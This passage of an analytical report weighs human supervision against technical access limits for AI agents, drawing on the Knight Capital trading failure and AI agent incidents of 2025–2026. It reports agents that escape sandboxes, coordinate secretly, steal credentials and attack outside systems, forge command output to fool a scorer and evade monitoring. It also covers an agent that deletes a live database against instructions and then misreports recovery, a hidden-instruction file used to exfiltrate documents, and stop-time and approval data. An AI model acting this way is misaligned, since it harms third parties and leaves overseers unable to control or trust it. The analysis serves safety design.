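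The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains why a person watching would be too slow. A faulty program might send 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff took two minutes to notice, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC concluded that controls on financial risk "must be automated and applied on a pre-trade basis". One commenter proposed counting only completed trades towards the limit, so orders would be blocked only after a breach. The SEC rejected this because a broker's exposure begins when its orders go out.

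The release also covers how to cap total spending when no single system tracks it, a problem that any deployer of agents will meet when it sets a spending cap. A broker may give a customer $1 million of credit to use on five exchanges, none of which has a record of the total. The SEC says the broker can set a limit of $200,000 on each exchange, but cannot raise one exchange's limit because another's is unused. A shop whose agent pays for delivery vans, packaging and advertising through three separate services could divide its budget in the same way. This is safe but wasteful, since the agent may run out of money for vans while the advertising budget sits unused.

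Knight Capital, a large American broker, was subject to this rule when its trading system failed on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician updating the system had missed one of its eight servers. When the market opened, an old function on that server began sending orders repeatedly, without accounting for those that had gone through. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million.

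People had several chances to intervene. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The main monitoring tool, which the SEC says "relied entirely on human monitoring", then showed senior staff a large position building up. The tool did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. While searching for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse.

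Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected that limit to the system that sent the orders. Enforcing the limit therefore depended on staff, and the orders continued while the firm's unwanted positions grew into the billions.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, after staff left test data in use when live trading began. It responded by restricting the hours of the system involved, making it stop after a trade and adding an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised these changes as too narrow, because Knight never asked more generally whether it could block erroneous orders from any of its systems.

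This complicates the argument's first premise, because the lesson of a failure depends on how broadly the organisation describes it. Knight's response was adequate if the failure was "we traded on test data", but if it was "our system sent orders that nobody intended", Knight needed a limit covering the whole firm. The furniture shop can likewise block that one schedule or prevent the agent from sending any customer's data to another customer. The broader description is more useful as long as it still suggests a particular limit, unlike "the agent made a mistake", which would justify almost any restriction.

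Supporters of human supervision can also cite the Knight case. The SEC found that either a simple double-check of the software update or acting on the e-mails could have averted the event. But a firm-wide limit would also have capped losses from mistakes that the double-check would not have caught. Such a limit was feasible, since Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced that the case was the first enforcement action under the rule.

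Other firms have confused warnings with limits. FINRA's *Market Access Controls* describes brokers whose "soft" blocks on bond orders displayed a warning but let the orders through. FINRA's later guidance, *Market Access Rule*, includes checking whether "hard" blocks work. A deployer that installs a policy check for its agent should likewise test it by having the agent request something forbidden and seeing whether the request fails.

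Trading is easier to limit than most of the work that agents do. Every order has a price and a quantity, and a disastrous series of orders usually looks abnormal in one or the other. Every order to an exchange also passes through a registered broker, so the broker is an obvious place for the law to require a check. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that work with files, browsers and command lines in a lasting workspace. Such an agent can cause harm in many more ways, and the harmful action may look ordinary. The SEC's argument from speed is also weak for slow work, such as the shop's catalogue drafts.

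Knight's legal position also differed because the rule already required it to have automatic limits before either of its losses. Its duty to have them therefore did not arise from a known failure. No comparable rule spells out such limits for a furniture shop's e-mail agent, so the claim that the shop must adopt them rests mainly on reasonable care.

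## What went wrong in the documented incidents

The Therac-25 and Knight Capital cases come from industries that have investigated accidents for decades. The public record on AI agents is much shorter, and most of it comes from the companies whose agents caused the incidents. The cases are easier to compare on four points: what the agent could access, what people were doing, which safeguard failed, and whether anyone had an earlier warning.

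The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the case with the most published detail. OpenAI released a technical report on 26 August, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an outside investigation the same day.

### What OpenAI's agents could reach

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. The agents worked in sandboxes without a direct internet connection. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products, because it wanted to know what the models could do without them. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the outside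 investigation, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released.

The agents sometimes had to install software, so OpenAI let them request it from an internal package service called Artifactory. The service had internet access so that it could fetch the software from outside. This meant that the agents, which could not go online themselves, could send requests to a program that was online. Many of the agents shared one credential for the service.

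### From the first signs to the breach

On 8 May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task that depended on files stored on the internet. The agent kept trying, and it attempted to break into the package service but failed. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note in the service asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately. They used the credential OpenAI had given them, so they did not yet need to break into anything.

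By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw both an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice in its report. Responders did not discover until July that agents had held administrator rights over the service since the evening of 26 June.

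Late on 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it broke down. The next day another alert led responders to the administrator-level break-in, and OpenAI took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July it had a rebuilt version running. It removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaw through which agents had become administrators, and restricted the kinds of request they could make. That afternoon the rebuilt service blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent was on the internet again.

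The agents rebuilt their message board the same day. On 9 July one of them tried to go online directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. It then got out through the package service using another flaw. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories. Greenblatt estimates that about 1,200 agents were on the message board that week and that 700 of them joined the attack.

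When Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual activity in the company's research systems, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

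### How people and barriers both failed

Responders had a good opportunity to intervene on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. They received an alert, traced it to the right evaluation, and understood how the agents were using the package service. But they wrongly judged that the problem could wait, and a faster alert would not have corrected that mistake.

OpenAI also failed to pass on what its staff had learned. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders had seen it in June. But the people leading the July response did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's blog post accompanying the technical report. These leaders appear to have treated the problem as a break-in at one service, to be fixed before work resumed.

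OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on how serious these lapses were. In the technical report, OpenAI says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the blog post it says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the breach, because other runs could use the same package service. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded the research model for probing its surroundings when its normal tools did not work, so the model would probably have done the same in its next test. Stopping the run might still have led someone to examine the service a week earlier.

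OpenAI responded to a known failure by strengthening its technical limits, and agents got past them within two days. This complicates the view that a known failure calls for technical limits. Supporters of limits can reply that OpenAI's limits still let the agents send requests to a package service with internet access. OpenAI blocked one way of abusing that connection, and the agents found another. Knight Capital had made a similar mistake when it responded to its first loss by correcting only the particular error. On 20 July OpenAI cut its research sandboxes off from the package service altogether. It could have done so on 5 July without knowing about the second flaw, though this would have somewhat hindered its research.

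OpenAI had automated monitors that might have helped, but it was not running them on the evaluations in question. These monitors use a second model to read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes out as it works. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident, so the test was an easy one. People would also have had to act on the alert, and on 27 June people received an alert and let the run continue.

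The agents' own restraint was unreliable too. Some read the message board, called the activity unethical and refused to join. One hesitated before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then ran it after another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. An approval step that exists only in the model's reasoning can fail because the agent may accept approval from anyone.

The outside investigators also found that many of the agents had worked out how to produce answers without solving their tasks, and saw a risk that the automatic scorer would detect this. Greenblatt reports that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and that they also tried to hide the evidence of cheating. In more than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent had made a command appear to do something it had not done. The examples the investigators saw were easy to spot, and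 the agents never succeeded in altering the original record. The agents were trying to fool the scorer and seldom showed signs of trying to deceive people, but a better forgery would have misled a supervisor who relied on the same record.

### Replit and Amazon

OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier. In two earlier cases the agents did damage with permissions that people had given them.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose customers create programs by describing what they want. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the database. Lemkin described the episode on social media, and Replit's chief executive,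 Amjad Masad, apologised and called the deletion unacceptable.

Lemkin was an attentive supervisor. He had been posting about the project for days and had already complained that the agent invented data and ignored his instructions, so he had some warning. But his ban on changes was only an instruction to the model, and the agent could still alter the live data. If the database had held every deletion until he confirmed it, his supervision would probably have worked. Giving the agent a separate copy of the data to work on would have protected the original even without his supervision.

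The second case is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, had caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, the previous December. Engineers had allowed the agent to change a system, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent had an engineer's permissions, and its changes did not require the second person's approval that engineers normally need.

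Amazon attributes the outage to human error. It says that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or a manual change. Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, and that the outage affected only the service customers use to examine their cloud costs, in one region.

Even if Amazon is right that the agent was incidental, it blames the outage on a misconfigured access control, which is a reason to tighten permissions. Requiring a second engineer's approval might also have prevented the outage. Neither account establishes whether a human engineer with the same permissions would have chosen to delete the whole environment.

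### Tests that reached real organisations

Anthropic discovered its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic began the review on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest incident dated from April.

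Anthropic was running these tests with an outside company, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the two had left the test machines connected to the internet. Neither company knew, so both were relying on a technical limit that did not exist. Claude could get online without escaping from anything. The written instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it had reason to treat whatever it found as part of the exercise.

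The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In the most serious incident, the invented target had the same name as a real company. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 got into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the systems were real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public registry after it had convinced itself that the registry was simulated. Fifteen real systems ran the software in the roughly one hour before the registry's automatic checks removed it. An internal research model broke into the third organisation, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

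Human supervision had little chance of catching the problem because nobody watched the runs as they happened or read the transcripts closely afterwards. The two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the logs in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model's aims. That is a reasonable description of the missing barrier, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the systems were real.

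Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access for a cyber security challenge, so, as Scientific American points out, they did not break out of a sandbox. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its misuse filters disabled.

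In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to help get it approved. The project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence that anyone was harmed. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

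The maintainer's refusal is the clearest success of human judgement in any of these cases. It worked partly because the agent needed the maintainer's approval to get the code into the project. Agents needed no approval for some other actions, such as sending malicious files to real people. The maintainer was also a target of the agent and had no part in running the test, so AISI could not have counted on that person to supervise it.

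OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, four days before AISI's incident began, gave AISI warning that agents under test might attack outsiders. The warning was only general, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed environment and AISI was using an open one. An open environment is, if anything, a reason for more caution.

### The cases compared

| Case | What the agent could reach | What people were doing | What failed | Earlier warning |
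|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A customer's live database | The customer was directing the agent and had banned changes | The ban was only an instruction | The customer had complained that the agent ignored him |
| Amazon, December 2025 | A live cloud service, with an engineer's permissions | An engineer let the agent make changes, reportedly without a second approval | Permissions were too broad | None publicly established |
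| Anthropic, from April 2026 | The open internet, by mistake | Nobody was monitoring the runs live | The expected block on internet access was missing | None known before April; OpenAI's disclosure prompted the July review |
| OpenAI, May to July 2026 | An internal service with internet access | Staff investigated an alert and let the run continue | Human judgement, internal communication and the sandbox | Signs in May, an alert on 27 June and a shutdown on 5 July |
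| AISI, July 2026 | The open internet, on purpose | An outside maintainer rejected malicious code | No limit kept agents away from real people | OpenAI's public disclosure four days earlier |

Every case in the table involved broad or unintended access, but the table cannot show that access limits work better than supervision. After an accident, an investigator can almost always find a permission that, if narrower, would have prevented it, and can usually also find a moment when somebody should have said no. OpenAI's case is the only one here in which an organisation is known to have tried both safeguards against the same behaviour, and both failed.

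### Limits of the evidence

Most of the facts come from organisations with an interest in how the public sees them. OpenAI chose what the outside investigators would examine. Greenblatt states that their work covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, with nearly all the data from 7 to 13 July. It did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The decision of 27 June therefore lies outside the independent review, and the public knows about it only because OpenAI disclosed it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour, which The Decoder reports would include searching a model's training data for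 similar incidents.

Incident databases do not solve this problem, because they mostly collect what companies have already published. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's published descriptions of its models, which may only mean that Anthropic discloses more than its competitors. Another 18 were the ones METR found most interesting in its own evaluations. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database, has an AI-written summary that repeats Anthropic's explanation that the test environments were misconfigured. Such entries make incidents easier to find, but they are not independent investigations.

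METR's catalogue favours supervision in one respect, because no agent in its 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. Routine monitoring could therefore have caught all 44. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or catch.

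Most reports also omit the total number of tasks from which the failures came, so nobody outside Replit or Amazon can say how many jobs their agents finished safely for each one that went wrong. Anthropic and AISI do give totals. Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, whereas AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in twelve. This roughly two-thousandfold difference does not necessarily mean that AISI's agents were that much more dangerous. AISI had deliberately connected them to the internet and counted any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations. The furniture shop could not use either figure to estimate how often to expect another leak. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler made a similar point about the first two disclosures, arguing that they showed a real risk but did not establish a pattern across the industry.

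The 2026 cases all come from tests in which the developers had removed some of their usual protections. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked the surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. If so, the incidents probably exaggerate the danger of the same models in ordinary use. They are better evidence about sandboxes, because a developer that removes the other protections is relying on the sandbox to contain the model.

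Finally, supervision that works seldom leaves a public record. AISI described the maintainer's refusal only because it was already investigating its own agents. The furniture shop's clerk may have caught many bad messages before the one she let through, but probably nobody recorded them. Technical limits leave a better record because software usually logs blocked requests, but companies rarely publish those logs.

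## Whether people can stop an agent in time

Experiments and records of everyday use are a better guide than incident reports to how often supervision works. A supervisor has to notice a harmful action, understand what it would do, and stop it in time. Companies have published a good deal of data on whether people notice harmful actions. Much of what researchers have written about whether people understand them is argument rather than data, and only a few events show how long it takes to stop an agent.

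### Whether supervisors notice

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists studied people who supervise machines. They use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Bainbridge (1983) described a related problem as an irony of automation. The more of a job a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites two later works. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) showed that people misuse automation when they misjudge how far to rely on it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed that people may accept an AI system's recommendation when checking it takes more effort than trusting it. The furniture shop's clerk faces that choice with every attachment, since opening the file takes a minute and approving it takes a second.

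The best current data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which for a long time asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 per cent.

People who approve nearly every request may still be reading them. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect supervisor will approve 99.9 per cent of requests. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting a job, so they do not approve everything, though many may simply have wanted the job done differently.

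To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command. The command was only shown on the screen, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, a second model that blocks commands it classifies as dangerous, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

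Anthropic had an interest in these results because it published them to explain why it was replacing approval requests with its own automated check. The testers also had little to lose by approving a bad command, and someone guarding her own company's database might check more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was more obviously dangerous than the shop's delivery schedule. The experiment is stronger evidence about people who approve requests in the middle of other work than about a clerk whose whole job is to check messages.

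People and software may also tend to miss the same things. The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only 6 of those, about 5 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked. Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that people did worse where the software had also failed, perhaps because those commands looked more harmless. If so, adding a clerk to a technical limit helps less than the shop would expect from her overall success rate.

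Anthropic found a similar difference in real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because another model graded the harm and people who prefer manual approval may do different work.

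Many users no longer see approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval switched off. An approval step offers no protection if the supervisor can turn it off to save time. The furniture shop's manager could prevent this by controlling the setting himself, but his clerks might then approve everything without reading it.

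Some experienced users seem to watch the agent instead of approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time, and that this rose to more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. The paper counts a turn as the work an agent does between starting and next stopping. Experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for new users.

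Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, not a loss of interest. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The reasons for interrupting matter more than the number. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted, 32 per cent were to supply missing technical information or correct the agent. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections in the first group may have prevented harm, but that group also includes fixes for ordinary programming mistakes.

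Another figure in the same study is more encouraging for supporters of supervision. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. If a deployer required approval only for irreversible actions, an agent that took 500 actions a day would ask about four times, and a supervisor could read each request properly. Claude classified these actions too, but it could see little of the customers' wider systems, so the true share may differ. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an e-mail to a customer. The furniture shop's agent does this with every reply, so the shop would avoid few approvals this way.

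### Whether supervisors understand

A supervisor who reads every request from an agent may still not realise what approving it would do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that this gets worse the longer people work with agents. Supervisors need to know the job and be in the habit of questioning what they see, and they maintain both by doing the work themselves. As they hand over more of it, they get less practice and become worse at recognising mistakes, while newcomers may never learn the job well enough to supervise it. The paper adds that training can make the problem worse. For example, if developers train later models on people's approvals, careless approvals may teach those models that mistakes are acceptable.

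A clerk who answered the shop's customers for ten years before the agent arrived would know that a delivery schedule lists everyone's address, but one who joined later might never have opened a schedule. The argument is plausible, but it goes further than the measurements behind it. The work is a position paper that draws on other people's studies. Some found that users take a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Another found that experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. There is also early evidence that people who write essays with an AI model show reduced brain connectivity.

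These findings show that people rely on AI systems too readily and perhaps think less while using them. To test whether supervision itself erodes skill, researchers would need to follow supervisors for months and see whether they catch fewer harmful actions. Anthropic's experiment found a decline within a single session, which more likely reflects fatigue or habit than lost skill. The cause determines whether the shop's clerk needs a break or more practice at the job. The paper proposes remedies for both fatigue and lost skill, including rotating supervisors and preserving their skill at the underlying work.

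Shi and DiFranzo focus more on what supervisors can see. They argue that when people stop checking each step, checking is still needed but moves into the software around the agent, such as its permissions, its records and the points where someone can stop it. The user may receive a short summary of a long job, sometimes written by the system that did the work, and that summary can leave out the step that mattered.

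One study examined 63 documents about agents to see how much of this software the public can inspect. Of the documents, 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation and other professional sources. Thirty-seven of the 63 clearly described how a system records the agent's actions, but only 6 were clear about where a person or a rule could step in, and only 2 about how to recover from a mistake. A shop choosing an agent from such documents could probably learn that it keeps a log, but not when a clerk could stop it.

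The count measures only what organisations disclose, and a developer may have good controls that it has not described. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents for their detail, so the sample is not representative. The count illustrates their larger claim, that a good record can become a substitute for the power to intervene, but cannot prove it. The furniture shop's accident is consistent with that claim, since even a complete log would not have restored the 400 addresses.

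Users have one important advantage over software in understanding an agent's actions, because they know what they asked for. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a project, for example, knows whether she meant it to delete her colleagues' work. Anthropic tested an early version of its automated check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the check missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

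For this reason, Anthropic said that the check was no replacement for careful human review of changes to high-stakes systems, and it still recommended that review when it made the check the default for many users in August 2026. The two sets of results are compatible because a person may do better than the software when concentrating on one important change, but probably not after approving fifty commands.

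Expert staff with a clear alert can also misjudge what they see, as OpenAI's responders did on 27 June.

### How long it takes to stop an agent

The most informative timing comes from an OpenAI incident on 20 September 2026, two months after the company had linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. An agent in a training run got past its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's response was quick by most standards. Business Today reports that the company's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

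Stopping the run took much longer. OpenAI had expected it to stop automatically, but it did not, which led to confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff shut it down manually about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. California's complaint alleges a two-hour delay, IBTimes UK reports. That allegation is unproven, but OpenAI has confirmed that the delay was long.

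Detection took only about a tenth of the total time. Even with an instant alert, the run would have lasted about two and a half hours. The rest of the delay came from an automatic stop that failed and from people who were unsure what its failure meant. They may have assumed that the run was allowed to continue because it was still going. A deployer that combines supervision with automatic stops therefore needs to tell its staff what to do when an automatic stop fails.

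This was a single event, and OpenAI has not described any harm to the chatbot's owner. It is still a strong test of supervision because OpenAI had specialist responders and had strengthened its monitoring after July. A furniture shop with one clerk working on a Saturday would probably take more than three minutes to start reviewing an alert.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that cuts off a research job's access to its model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If the service breaks down, it refuses all requests, according to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring system has decided to intervene. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the service. Control Room could have replaced the manual shutdown in September, but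 it would not have helped a reviewer who was unsure whether to stop the run.

Even 35 seconds is too long for some work. The trading program in the SEC's example, which sends 1,000 orders a second, would send 35,000 in that time. The service also cannot recall anything the agent has already sent.

### What OpenAI's replay of the July incident adds

The best evidence that people could have stopped the July attack comes from a test that OpenAI described on 29 October. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its improved monitoring switched on. The security team would have received an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes that this warning "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted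 environments*. In the real incident, the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came six days after the breach had ended, going by the dates in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The timings from September support this. If responders in July had received the earlier alert and taken two and a half hours to stop the agents, they would still have finished more than 27 hours before the breach. When an attack takes days to develop, responders can have time to stop it even if their response is confused.

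The July breach was also a poor test of what supervision can do, because OpenAI had left its behaviour monitors off. The company has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A supporter of supervision can fairly argue that the breach shows the risk of neglecting monitoring and is no reason to abandon it.

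However, OpenAI designed and ran the replay itself, on a case it already knew, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the result. An earlier test had the same weakness. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved and reported that new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones. In a stronger test, outsiders would plant new kinds of misbehaviour without warning the people responsible for monitoring.

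A replay also doesn't test whether people will interrupt expensive research for what might be a false alarm. The September event was a better test of this because nobody had prepared for it. The monitoring worked well, but the response was slow.

Whether two and a half hours is soon enough depends on the harm. It would have been soon enough in July, but too late for the harmful software that Anthropic's agent published, which outside systems ran within about an hour.

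All these timings assume that the monitoring keeps working. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI said in October that agents used inside the company had been able to interfere with its monitoring. The complaint also cites OpenAI research that found more capable models harder to supervise, so the company has reason to expect the same of its future models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes checks during training and before release on how reliably monitors can detect a model's unsafe behaviour. Those checks might reveal that detection has become less reliable before an incident does, but a fast alert about one model is weak evidence that monitors will flag its successor as quickly.

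### How many harmful actions a supervisor has to catch

A supervisor's success also depends on how many harmful actions she has to catch. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent with broad access attempts 50 harmful actions in a year and the supervisor has a 90 per cent chance of catching each one, a far higher rate than Anthropic's testers achieved. She would miss five on average, and her chance of catching all 50 would be about 0.5 per cent (0.9^50).

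Now suppose that technical limits block most of the attempts and only two or three reach her. She has an 81 per cent chance of catching them all if two reach her and a 73 per cent chance if three do, an average of about 77 per cent. She is no more attentive than before, but she has far fewer opportunities to make a mistake.

The calculation assumes that whether she catches one action has no effect on whether she catches the next. Real mistakes tend to cluster, because a clerk who is tired at four o'clock is still tired at five. In an extreme case, all 50 attempts would come on one day, and she would catch everything on nine days out of ten and nothing on the tenth. Her chance of catching all 50 would then be 90 per cent, with or without the limits. The limits would still help on the day she catches nothing, because two or three harmful actions would get through instead of 50.

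It also assumes that the attempts that the limits miss are no harder to spot than the rest. Anthropic's results give some reason to doubt this, since its testers did worst on the commands that the automated check had let through. If the clerk catches only half of what the limits miss, her chance of catching both of two attempts falls from 77 per cent to 25 per cent, which is still much better than 0.5 per cent.

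The best argument for supervision is that the clerk may not need to catch all 50 harmful actions. If the manager switches the agent off the first time the clerk catches one, the agent never attempts the rest. If the clerk catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and her mistakes are independent, there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing gets through before the agent is off, even without technical limits. The shop then has to do without the agent until it finds the cause.

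This rule depends heavily on how attentive the supervisor is. If she caught 13.6 per cent of harmful actions, the rate Anthropic measured, about six would get through on average before she caught one. The rule also requires someone to switch the agent off once she has caught a harmful action, which OpenAI's staff did not do on 27 June.

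## Whether access limits hold, and what they cost

The calculation in which a supervisor had to catch only two or three of the 50 harmful actions depends on technical limits blocking the rest. Real limits may block fewer. Someone may set them up wrongly, or a permitted channel may give an agent access to more than anyone realised. An agent may also do harm by combining permissions that are harmless separately, and people may loosen a limit until it blocks very little.

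### Wrong settings and open channels

The furniture shop's manager might restrict the agent's account to single orders but forget that the agent's settings still contain an older password to the whole database. Nobody would notice, because the agent would answer customers normally either way. In a similar fault, Anthropic's test machines were connected to the internet without anyone knowing.

A limit can also take effect too late. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it works there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three security flaws, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, in which the program acted on material in the folder before the user answered. Anthropic fixed them by making the program wait for the answer.

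A check also covers only the actions that pass through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight arrangements for checking them. For example, a checkpoint between the agent and its outside tools misses what the agent does directly on its own computer. By their analysis, five of the routes escape every arrangement that does not monitor the operating system. They tested only four of the routes in practice.

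Other limits fail even when they work as designed. Anthropic's Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, could connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the agent needs to run. An outsider showed that a file with hidden instructions could make the agent upload the user's documents to someone else's Anthropic account. The network check allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the session's own credential, and has concluded that approving an address means approving everything an agent can do there. OpenAI's package service was also an approved channel in July. If the furniture shop lets its agent use a courier's website to book collections, the agent can probably also send messages through the site's contact form.

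### How limits loosen

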